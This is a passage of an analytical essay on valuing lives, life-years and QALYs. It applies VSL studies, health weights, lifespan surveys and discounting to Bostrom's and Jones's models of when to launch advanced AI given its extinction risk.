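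Part of the drop after middle age occurs because people born earlier had lower lifetime incomes. After adjusting for year of birth, the two economists find that the value of a life peaks at $7.8 million at age 46 and is $5.1 million at 62. On these adjusted figures, a year of life is worth the most at 54, about $401,000. At 62 it is still worth about $350,000, more than for any worker under 40.

Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, find a similar pattern by age using a different method. They assume an average VSL of $6.3 million between ages 25 and 55, then use wage and spending data to work out how the value changes over a lifetime. The rest of a person's life is worth about $7 million near age 30, $5 million at 50 and $2 million by 70. The value of a year of life peaks at over $350,000 around age 50 and falls by more than half by 80, as health and spending decline.

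The evidence isn't entirely consistent. V. Kerry Smith and colleagues (2004), whose work Aldy and Viscusi review, found a VSL of $14 million for workers aged 61 to 65, but also large negative values for workers under 51. Negative values would mean those workers accept lower pay to face more danger, which makes the whole set of estimates hard to trust.

The wage studies give good reason to doubt that every year of life has the same value, but they don't supply values that models of AI risk could use instead. Aldy and Viscusi's data stop at age 62, and most of the people whom medicine could save are older than that. The estimates also reflect what people can afford. They imply that a 20-year-old's life is worth less than 40 percent of a 40-year-old's, although the younger person has far more life to lose. A planner could reasonably reject that ranking and give every year the same value, as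 long as the planner makes clear that this is an ethical choice and not a finding from the labor market.

### The "senior death discount"

In the early 2000s, the US government tried placing a lower value on older people's lives, and it went badly. In an alternative estimate of the benefits of Clear Skies, a proposal to reduce pollution from power plants, EPA valued a life at $3.7 million for younger people and $2.3 million for people over 70, about 37 percent less. In 2000, Canada had used a VSL 25 percent lower for people over 65, and in 2001 the European Commission recommended that the VSL decline with age.

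Critics called the adjustment the "senior death discount". The Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger* (2003) describes a small protest at which older people wore stickers advertising the 37 percent discount. EPA's administrator, Christine Todd Whitman, abandoned the adjustment in May 2003. The White House budget office then advised every agency to stop adjusting the VSL for age, and Congress barred spending on analyses that did so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* (2010).

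Circular A-4, issued that September, kept the ban on age adjustments to the VSL but let agencies report the value of life-years as well. It told them to use a higher value per year for older people, without specifying how much higher. Even a much higher value per year may not make the total for an older person equal the total for a younger one. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, a year is worth $400,000 to people over 65, who have 15 years left, and $200,000 to younger people, who have 40. The total is $6 million for the older person and $8 million for the younger one.

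Aldy and Viscusi recalculated the yearly benefits of Clear Skies using several methods. The program would have prevented an estimated 7,900 deaths a year, 6,000 of them among people aged 65 and over.

| Method | Benefits, under 65 | Benefits, 65 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same VSL for everyone ($6.3 million) | $12.0 billion | $37.8 billion | $49.8 billion |
| EPA's 37% discount | $12.0 billion | $23.8 billion | $35.8 billion |
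| VSLs by age, from wages | $11.9 billion | $22.9 billion | $34.8 billion |
| Same value for every life-year | $11.5 billion | $15.9 billion | $27.4 billion |

Counting life-years lowers the total by 45 percent, compared with 28 percent for the discount that caused the outrage. Under it, each older person's life is worth about $2.7 million, 58 percent less than the standard VSL. Officials banned the discount but kept life-year counting as an option, even though it lowers the total more. They also asked for a higher value per year in old age, which makes the reduction smaller.

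Some critics objected to making the comparison at all. Two defenders of the discount, Hahn and Wallsten, had imagined a fire chief forced to choose between rescuing seniors and toddlers. The Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* replies that a real town would have enough pumps to save both. That is a fair answer for air pollution, where a government can usually afford to protect both groups, but it works less well for the timing of AI. If waiting makes AI safer but delays cures, no launch date is best for both an 85-year-old and a 5-year-old.

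### What a year's delay costs

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. Suppose AI would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrives, and developers could postpone it for a year to make it safer. The delay would lead to 62 million more deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points would save 0.75 percent of the population on average, which is also 62 million lives. Counted in lives, the delay is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than 0.75 points. The VSL cancels out, so this threshold is the same whether a life is valued at $1 million or $10 million.

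(This assumes that the risk is small to begin with. If AI has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, a fifth of the people who die during the delay would have died anyway, and the break-even point falls to about 0.6 points.)

To repeat the calculation in life-years, an analyst needs to know how long the people who die each year would otherwise have lived. The Congressional Research Service's example gives people over 65 another 15 years, and Bostrom gives the average living person 40. If AI saves people from this year's causes of death but doesn't otherwise lengthen their lives, a year's delay costs 62 million × 15 = 930 million life-years. Extinction costs about 330 billion. The break-even reduction in risk is

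0.75 × 15/40 = 0.28 percentage points

so safety research has to achieve little more than a third as much to justify the delay.

The 15-year figure comes from an illustration of US policy, not from global death records. Many people in poor countries die young, so the world average may well be higher. With 25 years lost per death, the break-even point would be 0.47 points. Counting lives and counting life-years would give the same answer only if the people who die each year would otherwise have lived another 40 years on average, which is how long the typical living person has left.

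The break-even point also depends on how the years are valued. Discounting at 3 percent reduces 15 years to 11.9 and 40 years to 23.1, which raises the break-even point from 0.28 to 0.39 points. Murphy and Topel's values lower it to 0.21 points if each death during the delay counts as a loss of $2 million (their figure for a 70-year-old) and each death from extinction as a loss of $7 million (their figure for a 30-year-old).

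For modest medical gains, life-years seem the better unit. Saving a life only postpones a death, and a count of lives is the same whether the delay is six months or 60 years. The count can also include the same person several times. If doctors save a 90-year-old from pneumonia in January and from a stroke in June, they have prevented two deaths but may have added only a few years of life.

The choice of unit matters less if AI greatly extends life. The next table assumes that everyone alive when AI arrives gains the same number of years, except in the last row, where AI reverses aging and everyone has Bostrom's 1,400 years left.

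| Effect of AI on lifespan | Years lost per death during the delay | Years lost per person in an extinction | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary remaining lifespans | 15 | 40 | 0.28 points |
| 20 more years for everyone | 35 | 60 | 0.44 points |
| 100 more years for everyone | 115 | 140 | 0.62 points |
| Aging reversed | 1,400 | 1,400 | 0.75 points |

In the last row, the delay loses 87 billion life-years and extinction would lose 11.6 trillion, so the break-even point is 0.75 percentage points, the same as when counting lives. The two match because an 85-year-old who dies a month before AI arrives loses as many years as a child would. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases without slowing aging should therefore put much less weight on deaths during a delay than someone who expects it to make old people young again.

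Counting lives or life-years makes no difference in Jones's 2023 model or Bostrom's basic one. Both assume a constant death rate, so saving a life always adds as many years as the average person has left. The assumption is reasonable if AI reverses aging, but if AI only cures diseases, it overstates what people gain from being saved in old age.

A constant death rate also makes waiting look more dangerous than it is. In Bostrom's timing model, 2.5 percent of people die each year, more than three times the actual 0.75 percent. If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, he finds that the best delay is 8 months. With the actual death rate, the best delay is about 11 years, and the risk at launch is 6 percent instead of 18.6 percent. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged, but the best delay would still be several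 years.

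## Adjusting added years for health and quality of life

Counting life-years gives a year with severe dementia the same value as a year of hiking and travel. Counting quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) avoids this by weighting each year for health. The weights come mostly from surveys in which people make hypothetical choices.

### Where health weights come from

In a time trade-off, an interviewer describes a health problem and asks how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period with the problem. Someone who considers ten years of blindness as good as six years in full health gives blindness a weight of 0.6. Oliver (2022) uses the same weight in a teaching example, where five years of blindness equal 3 QALYs.

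A standard gamble uses risk instead of time. The person can stay blind for certain, or take a treatment that either restores full health or kills at once. If the two options seem equally good when the chance of a cure is 60 percent, the weight is again 0.6. The person would then accept up to a 40 percent risk of death to be cured, without gaining any extra years. Models of AI risk involve a very similar choice.

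All the common methods are prone to bias, as Oliver points out, and they don't measure quite the same thing. Some respondents consider certain conditions worse than being dead. Those conditions need negative weights, and researchers disagree about how low the weights should go.

The answers also depend on whom the interviewer asks. Bostrom cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, which implies a weight of at least 0.92. People who answered on the patients' behalf expected them to give up more. A year later, the surviving patients would give up even less.

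### The gap between long life and healthy life

Healthy life expectancy applies similar weights to an average life from birth to death. Hay, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Global, regional, and national trends in the morbidity gap*, estimate that world life expectancy was 73.8 years in 2023 and healthy life expectancy was 63.1. The gap grew from 8.8 years in 1990 to 10.7 in 2023, and it widened in 203 of 204 countries and territories.

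The 10.7-year gap comes from mostly milder problems spread over a much longer period, not from a decade of illness that starts at 63. A year lived at a weight of 0.9 adds only a tenth of a year to the gap. Back pain, depression, anxiety, hearing loss and falls are among the main causes. Few of these conditions kill, so an AI that only prevented deaths would leave most of the gap in place.

Garmany and Terzic (2024), in *Global Healthspan-Lifespan Gaps Among 183 World Health Organization Member States*, use different data and find a global gap of 9.6 years in 2019. The United States had the largest, at 12.4 years. American women's life expectancy rose by 1.5 years between 2000 and 2019, but their healthy life expectancy didn't rise.

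The worldwide record is better. Between 1990 and 2023, life expectancy rose by 9.2 years and healthy life expectancy by 7.2, or about 0.78 healthy years for each added year of life. The average over a whole life today is 0.855, so the added years were slightly less healthy than average but still mostly healthy.

### Healthy years, frail years and better health

AI-driven medicine could add healthy years, add frail ones, or improve health without lengthening life. To compare these outcomes, an analyst needs to know how healthy people would be in their remaining years without AI-driven medicine. *The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) puts the remaining life expectancy of a 40-year-old American at 39.5 years, equivalent to 30.4 years in full health. The average health weight for those years is therefore 0.77, which is lower than the figure for a whole life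 because health declines with age.

The table starts from 40 remaining years at that weight, or 30.8 QALYs, and the test is simply whether launching AI raises the expected total. The table doesn't discount future years, and the weight of 0.5 for a frail year is only an illustration.

| Effect of AI on a 40-year-old | QALYs left | Cut-off risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | – |
| Full health, no extra years | 40 | 23% |
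| 20 extra frail years | 40.8 | 25% |
| 20 extra years of today's average quality | 46.2 | 33% |
| 20 extra years in full health, first 40 unchanged | 50.8 | 39% |
| 60 years, all in full health | 60 | 49% |
| 1,360 extra frail years | 710.8 | 96% |
| 1,400 years, all in full health | 1,400 | 98% |

Full health with no added years of life justifies almost as much risk as 20 extra years in frail health. For a gain of 20 years, the highest justifiable risk ranges from 25 to 49 percent, depending on health. For a gain of more than a thousand years, health hardly affects this limit, because even frail years add up to far more than the 30.8 QALYs at stake.

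The 23 percent figure for full health alone depends on the weight of 0.77. If people valued their own remaining years as highly as most of the hospital patients did, that figure would be at most about 8 percent.

### The money value of slower aging

Scott and colleagues put dollar values on similar choices. Their model multiplies a person's utility from consumption and leisure by their health, and they set the average VSL for adults aged 25 to 65 at $11.5 million. They name their scenarios after fictional characters. In the Struldbrugg scenario, named after characters in *Gulliver's Travels*, people live longer but their health keeps getting worse. In the Dorian Gray scenario, they stay healthy but die no later than they otherwise would. In the Peter Pan scenario, they age more slowly, which improves both health and survival.

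| Gain for a 40-year-old | Value |
|---|---|
| One more year of life, with health declining as now (Struldbrugg) | $199,400 to $232,000 |
| One more healthy year, with no longer life (Dorian Gray) | $429,700 to $472,700 |
| One more year of life through slower aging (Peter Pan) | $333,900 |

An extra healthy year is worth about twice as much as an extra year of survival. But the 40-year-old has only about nine years' worth of ill health to remove, which limits the gains from better health without longer life (the "Dorian Gray" case). Longer life has no such limit, and good health adds more to its value as lives get longer. The first year gained through slower aging is worth about 1.6 times as much as the first year of longer life in declining health, using the midpoint of the range. By the thirtieth added year, the ratio is about 2.6 ($189,600 versus $74,300).

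Scott and colleagues value a slowdown in aging that adds one year of life at $37.6 trillion for the United States, and one that adds ten years at $367 trillion. The first total looks too low. About $29.7 trillion of it goes to people already alive, or roughly $91,000 each, but the values for individuals range from $178,700 at birth to $380,200 at age 80. The total for living Americans should therefore be at least twice as large. A follow-up by Scott, Ashwin and colleagues, *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, estimates the benefit of one more year at 4 to 5 percent of GDP annually across a range of countries.

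### Health in Jones's model

Jones leaves health out, so every year that lower mortality adds counts as another average year, even if the person living it is 150.

The model can include health as Scott and colleagues do, by multiplying each year's utility by a health score. If AI leaves average health unchanged, the multiplier cancels out and Jones's cut-offs stay the same. If AI raises average health from 0.855 to 1, then with a gamma of 2 the cut-off rises from 4.9 to 18.7 percent for 10 percent growth alone, and from 29.0 to 39.3 percent for growth with halved mortality. Full health without faster growth or longer life would justify a 14.5 percent risk, twice the 7.1 percent that Jones finds for infinite consumption.

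Worse health has the opposite effect. If people lived twice as long but their average health was 20 percent worse than today, the cut-off for growth with halved mortality would be 11.3 percent. A 29 percent drop would cancel the whole benefit.

### When life after AI is better than full health

Bostrom weights each year by quality of life, using q₀ for years before AI and q₁ for years after a successful launch. He tries cases in which life afterwards is twice or ten times as good. By his formula, these raise the 33.3 percent cut-off for a launch that adds 20 years to 66.7 percent and 93.3 percent, respectively.

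Bostrom calls the results quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), but they aren't QALYs in the usual sense. A standard health weight can't exceed 1, so going from an average of 0.77 to full health makes life only 1.3 times as good. Better health alone can double the weight only for someone whose weight today is 0.5 or less. Bostrom's numbers must therefore measure welfare in general, including the "great abundance" he expects after a successful launch.

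Greater wealth doesn't easily make life 2 or 10 times as good either. In Jones's utility function with a gamma of 2, even unlimited consumption raises the utility of a year only from 6 to 7, a factor of 1.17. Adding full health makes life about 1.5 times as good. Reaching a factor of 2 or 10 requires a utility function with less curvature, or new goods that money can't buy today.

The standard gamble shows how strong these assumptions are. If life after AI is twice as good as life in full health now, a healthy person should accept up to a 50 percent risk of immediate death to get it, even with no extra years. If it is ten times as good, they should accept up to 90 percent. Few healthy people would be likely to accept such risks. Bostrom argues that people whose lives are going badly could reasonably accept more risk than people who are comfortable. A factor of 2 is quite plausible for someone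 in constant pain, but it is a guess as an average for everyone.

### Why quality stops mattering for the launch date

When Bostrom's planner can choose how long to wait, even an enormous improvement in quality has a limited effect. The risk below which an immediate launch is best is

p* = (m₀ + ρ) / (m₀ + ρ + k) × (1 − A/C)

Here m₀ is the 2.5 percent mortality rate before the launch, ρ is the discount rate, and k is the rate at which safety research lowers the risk. A is the discounted value of a person's remaining life without AI, and C is its value after a successful launch.

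With 3 percent discounting, A is 1 ÷ 0.055 = 18.2 years. If quality stays the same, C is 1 ÷ 0.0307 = 32.6 years, so the expression in the second pair of brackets is 0.44. If safety improves by 10 percent a year, k is 0.105 and the fraction in front is 0.055 ÷ 0.160 = 0.343. Multiplying the two gives a threshold of 15.1 percent. Doubling the quality of life doubles C, which raises the second bracketed expression to 0.72 and the threshold to 24.7 percent.

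| Quality of life after AI | Launch immediately if risk is below | Best delay if risk starts at 20% | Best delay if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 15.1% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 1.3 times as good (full health) | 19.5% | 3 months | 8.9 years |
| Twice as good | 24.7% | none | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 32.4% | none | 4.1 years |
| Unlimited | 34.3% | none | 3.6 years |

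The threshold can't exceed 34.3 percent because A/C can't fall below zero. If life after AI is good enough, the years before the launch hardly count, and the planner cares only about people reaching life after AI. Each year of waiting reduces the value of reaching it by 5.5 percent, since 2.5 percent of people die and discounting takes off another 3 percent. At a risk of 34.3 percent, a year of safety research raises the chance of survival by the same proportion. Above that risk, research adds more value than waiting removes, however good life after AI may be.

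Quality affects the threshold this much only because the model discounts future years. Without discounting, the threshold is 18.6 percent if quality stays the same and at most 19.2 percent if it improves without limit. Discounting therefore lowers the threshold when AI only lengthens life, but raises it when AI also makes life much better, because an impatient planner wants the improvement sooner.

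### The disability objection

Disability advocates object that QALYs assign less value to saving a disabled person's life. With Oliver's weight of 0.6, a drug that gives a blind person five more years produces 3 QALYs, while the same five years for a sighted person in full health count as 5. An insurer that pays a fixed amount per QALY would pay 40 percent less for the blind person's years.

The weights may also be too low. Garmany and Terzic acknowledge that the surveys behind disability weights may over-represent people without the conditions. The hospital study gives some support to this worry, because other people underestimated how much the patients wanted to go on living.

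US law restricts QALYs for this reason. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids Medicare to use a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers or how much it pays. A 2024 HHS rule bars programs that receive HHS funding from denying care on the basis of measures that value longer life less for disabled people. These limits concern patients' access to care, but HHS still publishes a dollar value per QALY for analyzing regulations. According to *Health Risk and the Value of Life*, Norway, Sweden, the Netherlands and the UK accept a higher cost per QALY for severe diseases, and surveys find little public support for one threshold for everyone.

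In a model of AI risk, the quality weight often cancels out. Suppose a blind person has 40 years left, each weighted at 0.6, and AI would add 20 years without restoring sight. The person would have 24 QALYs without AI and 36 with it, so the highest acceptable risk of death is 33.3 percent, the same as for a sighted person. But if AI would restore sight and add no years, the model would justify up to a 40 percent risk of death on the blind person's behalf. Many blind people would presumably refuse that gamble if the weight came from sighted people imagining blindness.

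The weights also matter when a planner adds up gains and losses for different people. Most people who die while developers delay AI are old or ill. On Scott and colleagues' figures, someone with 15 years left has about 9.8 healthy years, compared with 30.8 for someone with 40 years left. Counting QALYs instead of years therefore gives the deaths of frail people less weight, much as the "senior death discount" did. A cut in extinction risk of 0.24 percentage points would then justify a year's delay, compared with 0.28 when counting years.

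The simplest alternative is to weight every added year equally, regardless of the person's health. This removes the penalty for disability, but it gives the same cut-off of 33 percent for 20 frail years as for 20 healthy ones, and a cut-off of zero for a cure that adds no years. An analyst can avoid the second problem by keeping equal weights and counting improvements in health separately. This seems fair to people who are already disabled, but it still overstates the benefit if AI mainly keeps people alive in worsening health.

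## Whether centuries of added life are worth as much per year

Weighting years for health still gives every healthy year the same value, whether it is a person's 50th or 1,000th. At the $250,000 a year that Jones's figures imply, 1,400 more years would be worth $350 million to one person. But that $250,000 is based on the choices of workers who accept small risks and expect ordinary lifespans, not on choices between 40 more years and 1,400.

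Economists who doubt that every year counts equally use a utility function for length of life. The most common choice is a power function, in which *T* more years are worth T^α. Every year counts the same when the exponent α is 1, but each additional year adds less than the one before when α is below 1. Bostrom uses 0.74 as his middle value for α, with 0.65 as the low value and 0.85 as the high one.

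At 0.74, doubling a person's remaining life makes it 1.67 times as valuable. The 200th year from now is worth about 66 percent as much as the 40th, and the 1,000th about 43 percent as much. A life of 1,400 more years is then worth about 14 times as much as 40 more years, not 35 times. The cut-off risk for an immediate launch becomes

p* = 1 − (40 / 1,400)^α

which is 92.8 percent, compared with 97.1 percent when every year counts equally. The next table applies the same formula to other exponents and to Bostrom's cautious case, in which AI adds only 20 years.

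| Exponent | Value of 1,400 years relative to 40 | Cut-off if AI gives 1,400 years | Cut-off if AI gives 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all years equal) | 35 times | 97% | 33% |
| 0.85 | 21 times | 95% | 29% |
| 0.74 | 14 times | 93% | 26% |
| 0.65 | 10 times | 90% | 23% |
| 0.415 | 4 times | 77% | 15% |

The cut-off for 1,400 years is very high even with the lowest exponent. It would fall below 50 percent only if the exponent were less than 0.2.

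The effect on timing is also moderate. Suppose safety improves by 10 percent a year, life after AI is twice as good, and the planner discounts at 3 percent. By Bostrom's formulas, an exponent of 0.74 raises the best delay from zero to about a year if the initial risk is 20 percent, and from 6.7 to about 8.4 years if it is 50 percent.

### Where the exponents come from

Bostrom cites two studies for his range. Bleichrodt and Pinto (2005) fitted power and exponential functions to people's choices about length of life. *Towards a better QALY model* (Abellán-Perpiñán, Pinto-Prades and colleagues, 2006) tested which function best predicts such choices.

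The working-paper version of the second study, *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, describes two surveys of the Spanish public. In the first, 977 people made time trade-offs for 43 health states, each lasting ten years and ending in death. In the second, 300 people compared ten-year periods in which only the first year varied and the other nine were healthy. The researchers used the first group's answers to predict the second group's. The predictions were significantly wrong for 34 of 41 health states when they counted every year equally, but for only nine when they used an exponent of 0.65. An exponential function did little better than counting years equally.

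In *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality*, Craig, Rand and colleagues asked 5,367 people to choose between shorter healthy lives and longer ones with health problems. Their overall exponent was 0.415, but it ranged from 0.403 for lifespans given in days to 0.654 for lifespans given in years. The lifespans in days were presumably shorter, so the difference could come from the wording or from the length of life. Either way, the figure for years is more relevant to AI, and it matches the Spanish result.

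In *Prospect theory in the health domain*, Attema, Brouwer and l'Haridon (2013) told 80 students in the Netherlands to imagine that they had 30 healthy years left, then offered them gambles that could add up to 20 more. The longest future any of them considered was 50 years. Bostrom's 1,400 years is 28 times as long, and 140 times as long as the ten years in the Spanish surveys. A power function with an exponent of 0.74 and a function that flattens out completely after 150 years could both fit answers about the next ten years, so those answers would not show which function was right about the 1,000th year.

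Economists who work on official values have not filled this gap. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions and Health Improvements*, a 2026 paper on reconciling the VSL with the values of life-years and QALYs, leaves nonlinear utility of duration to future research. It also cites evidence that people care about how a gain in life expectancy comes about as well as its size. If so, a single value per life-year may be wrong even for ordinary gains.

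### Impatience and fear of the gamble

An exponent below 1 may mean that people value later years less because they have already had many, or that they are impatient, since a year added to the end of life is also far in the future. Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the two explanations. Bostrom's timing model applies the exponent to years it has already discounted, so if the exponent partly measures impatience, the model counts that impatience twice and makes the best delay too long.

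When a survey uses gambles, the answers also reflect attitudes to risk. Bostrom treats people's reluctance to toss a coin for a doubled lifespan or immediate death as a sign that additional years lose value. The Dutch experiment suggests that pessimism about the odds could also explain it. The students avoided risk mostly because they treated a 50 percent chance of the better outcome as if it were about 46 percent. Once Attema and colleagues adjusted for this, the value of added years was close to linear.

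The students also disliked losses more than they liked gains. The typical student would accept an even chance of losing about four years only if it came with an even chance of gaining eight and a half. People could therefore refuse Bostrom's coin toss even if they valued every year equally. But Attema and colleagues note that most other studies, including Bleichrodt and Pinto's, find diminishing value even after correcting for how people treat probabilities. On balance, the evidence favors some decline in value over the next few decades of life.

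A different type of economic model treats the fear of death separately. In Jones's utility function, a single number, gamma, determines both how people feel about risk and how willing they are to let consumption rise and fall over time. Juan Carlos Córdoba and Marla Ripoll (2017), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Life*, use two numbers instead. Call aversion to the risk of death *a*, and reluctance to let consumption vary over time *b*. If consumption is constant, nobody discounts the future, and both numbers are below 1, this type of model gives a cut-off of

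p* = 1 − (m₁ / m₀)^[(1−a)/(1−b)]

where m₀ and m₁ are the mortality rates without and with AI, as before. If *a* and *b* are equal, the exponent is 1 and Bostrom's 97 percent returns. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.2, the exponent is 0.5. The cut-off is then 83 percent for 1,400 years and 18 percent for 60 years. (These two values are only an illustration.)

The formula has the same shape as the one for years of diminishing value, but here the 1,000th year can be as good as the first. People still refuse large gambles because they hate the risk of losing everything. A planner who dismisses the students' pessimism about odds as a mistake might still respect this aversion because it is a preference.

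### If later years stop counting

A power function never levels off, so a long enough life can justify almost any risk. The results differ greatly if years count fully up to a certain age and not at all after it. The table shows results for a 40-year-old who faces the death rates of US men, assuming that AI would lower everyone's yearly risk of death to Bostrom's 0.07 percent.

| Age after which years stop counting | Cut-off risk |
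|---|---|
| 70 | 6% |
| 90 | 21% |
| 120 | 49% |
| 200 | 74% |
| Never | 97% |

With a limit of 70, the only benefit of longer life is a better chance of reaching 70, which most 40-year-olds will do anyway. Better health or higher incomes could still justify more risk. The choice of age limit matters far more than the choice of exponent within the range the surveys support. An exponential function levels off more gradually. It is equivalent to discounting at a constant rate, and a rate of 3 percent gives a cut-off of 44 percent.

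### How long people want to live

Surveys of how long people want to live offer some guidance about where a limit might lie. In September 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 8,750 US adults until what age they would choose to live. Respondents could enter any age up to 200, but the average answer was 91, the median was 90, and only 5 percent chose 121 or older. American opinion seems stable, because an earlier Pew survey reported by BenefitsPRO (2013) also found a median ideal lifespan of 90. In that survey, 56 percent said they wouldn't want a treatment that let them live to 120.

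The 2025 question didn't promise good health, and many people may have pictured their last decades as years of illness. A survey of 1,000 Americans by Donner and colleagues, published in 2016, did ask about guaranteed health. According to *Bridging expectations and science*, 79.7 percent wanted to live past 120 with that guarantee, and 53.1 percent wanted to live indefinitely. Without it, 65.3 percent preferred to stop at 85. *Awareness, knowledge, and motivations about lifespan, healthspan, and Healthy Longevity Medicine* (Wang, Szücs and colleagues, 2025) instead describes the 65 percent as the share who wanted to live up to 85 with lasting mental or physical youthfulness. Both papers report that nearly 80 percent wanted to live past 120 if guaranteed good health.

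A 2024 survey in Singapore points the other way. Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications*, analyzed online and paper questionnaires from 2,003 adults. One question asked how long people would want to live if they could keep their best physical and mental health forever. About 65 percent chose between 60 and 90 years, and only about 8 percent wanted more than 120. The answer bands were 30 years wide, so they don't distinguish someone who wanted to live to 61 from someone who wanted to live to 89, but that can't explain a gap between 8 and 80 percent.

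Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that culture plays a part, since earlier research found that people in Hong Kong and Taiwan wanted shorter lives than Americans and Germans did. *How Long Would You Like to Live?* describes a 2018 internet survey of 1,500 Japanese people, whose average desired lifespan was 77.1 years. That was four years below the life expectancy of Japanese men at the time and ten years below that of women.

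*Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports a small British survey about whole populations rather than respondents' own lives. Of 198 people, 69 percent preferred a world of 2 million people living 100 years to one of 64 million living 75 years, even though the larger population had 24 times as many life-years. The preference for longer lives over more lives began to reverse at about 150 years.

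None of these answers gives a price for added years of life. A person who says today that they want to live to 90 may feel differently at 89 in perfect health, much as the hospital patients over 80 wanted to go on living more than others expected. Still, the Singapore answers, taken at face value, would give a government little reason to count centuries of added life, while the American answers about guaranteed health would give it good reason to count them.

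### Fair innings and the full cup

Philosophers have argued for similar limits on other grounds. The "fair innings" view, which the philosopher John Harris discussed in 1985 and the health economist Alan Williams developed in 1997, holds that everyone has a claim to a normal lifespan. On this view, someone who dies at 30 has had less than a fair share, so people who would otherwise die young should get priority when medical resources are scarce. The view concerns fairness between people, so it doesn't imply that an 80-year-old's next year is worth less to them. Harris himself has argued that there is a duty to extend life without limit, because saving a life and postponing a death are the same thing.

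Bostrom notes that a fair innings would presumably grow if lifespans did. If people normally lived to 500, someone who died at 100 would be cheated. He distinguishes this from what he calls the "full cup" view (the first row of the table above), on which a person gains little from living beyond about 70, however long people normally live. On that view, a launch offers the young little extra life and threatens the years they were likely to get anyway, while the old have little to lose. Bostrom accepts that the full cup view would make the best delay significantly longer.

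He also doubts that people have a weaker claim to treatment merely because they have already lived longer. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a therapy that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. He thinks their claims are equally strong, or that the 20-year-old's may be stronger. The example is an objection to counting the years a person has already had, but not to the fair innings view, since both patients would die at the same age without the therapy.

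Bostrom replies that people who hold the full cup view confuse age with what usually comes with it. People past 70 often face illness, loneliness and the loss of independence. He sees no reason why their years should stop being valuable if AI restored their health and their friends stayed alive too. The American answers about guaranteed health support him, but most respondents in Singapore chose an ordinary lifespan even with perfect health. However, the survey didn't specify whether friends and family would also live on, which is a large part of what Bostrom has in mind.

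### Whether a very long life would become tedious

The philosopher Bernard Williams's 1973 essay *The Makropulos Case* gives a reason to expect a limit to the value of added life, even in perfect health. It discusses a character in a play by Karel Čapek who takes an elixir and stays 42 for three centuries. At 342 she is bored and emotionally cold, and she lets herself die. Williams argues that desires such as finishing a project or raising a child give people a reason to stay alive. Those desires run out if a person's character stays the same for long enough, but if it keeps changing, the person who exists centuries from now may want such different things that today's person has little reason to care about that future.

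John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in 1994 that many pleasures don't run out. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove it is possible may never need to do it again, but people enjoy music, good food, sex and friendship all their lives without tiring of them, provided they leave enough time in between. This seems right about boredom but does less to answer the worry about changing character, although people already accept a good deal of change between 20 and 80 and still plan for old age.

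Williams was writing about living forever, and his argument has less force against a life that is only very long. If each year kept its full value until age 342, the age of Čapek's character, and had no value after that, the cut-off for a 40-year-old would still be 85 percent. The cut-off would fall to about 20 percent only if boredom set in at about 90. People who could choose when to die would also not have to endure the tedious centuries.

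## Discounting future lives and the Keeler–Cretin paradox

Most of the years in a 1,400-year life lie centuries away. Even if each is as good as a year now, an analyst has to decide whether a benefit in 2300 counts as much as the same benefit today. Analysts almost always discount money, and a well-known argument from 1983 holds that anyone who does so has to discount lives at the same rate. Many people find it strange to discount life at all, since a year of life doesn't seem less valuable for being lived later.

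### A program that always looks better next year

Suppose a health program costs $1 million and saves ten life-years, or $100,000 per life-year. An analyst discounts the cost at 3 percent a year but doesn't discount the life-years. If the government postpones the program for ten years, the discounted cost falls to $744,000, while the ten life-years still count as ten. The cost per life-year is now $74,400. A 50-year delay lowers it to about $22,800, and a 100-year delay to about $5,200. Since waiting always seems better, the government never starts the program.

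In *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects*, Keeler and Cretin (1983) used this result to argue for discounting costs and life-years at the same rate. If the analyst discounts life-years at 3 percent too, ten life-years saved in 50 years count as 2.28 today, and the program costs $100,000 per life-year whenever it starts. With a lower positive rate for life-years, delay would still reduce the cost per life-year. At 1 percent, it would drop to about $37,500 after 50 years.

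The result holds only if the cost of saving a life-year rises more slowly than the investment grows. If the government invests the $1 million at 3 percent, it has $4.38 million after 50 years. If saving a life-year still costs $100,000, that money saves 44 life-years instead of ten. But if the cost has risen by 4 percent a year, it is $711,000 by then and the money saves only six, so a government that doesn't discount life-years would do better to spend the money now.

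### Replies from economists and philosophers

One reply is that a year of life will be worth more money in the future, because people will be richer and will pay more for it. Suppose the value of a life-year rises by 2 percent a year. An analyst could price each future life-year in dollars and discount the dollars at 3 percent, or count life-years and discount them at about 1 percent. The two methods give the same answer, so it is consistent to use a lower rate for life-years than for money. Gravelle and Smith (2001), in *Discounting for health effects in cost–benefit and cost‐effectiveness analysis*, make this argument and conclude that the paradox is irrelevant to the choice of discount rate.

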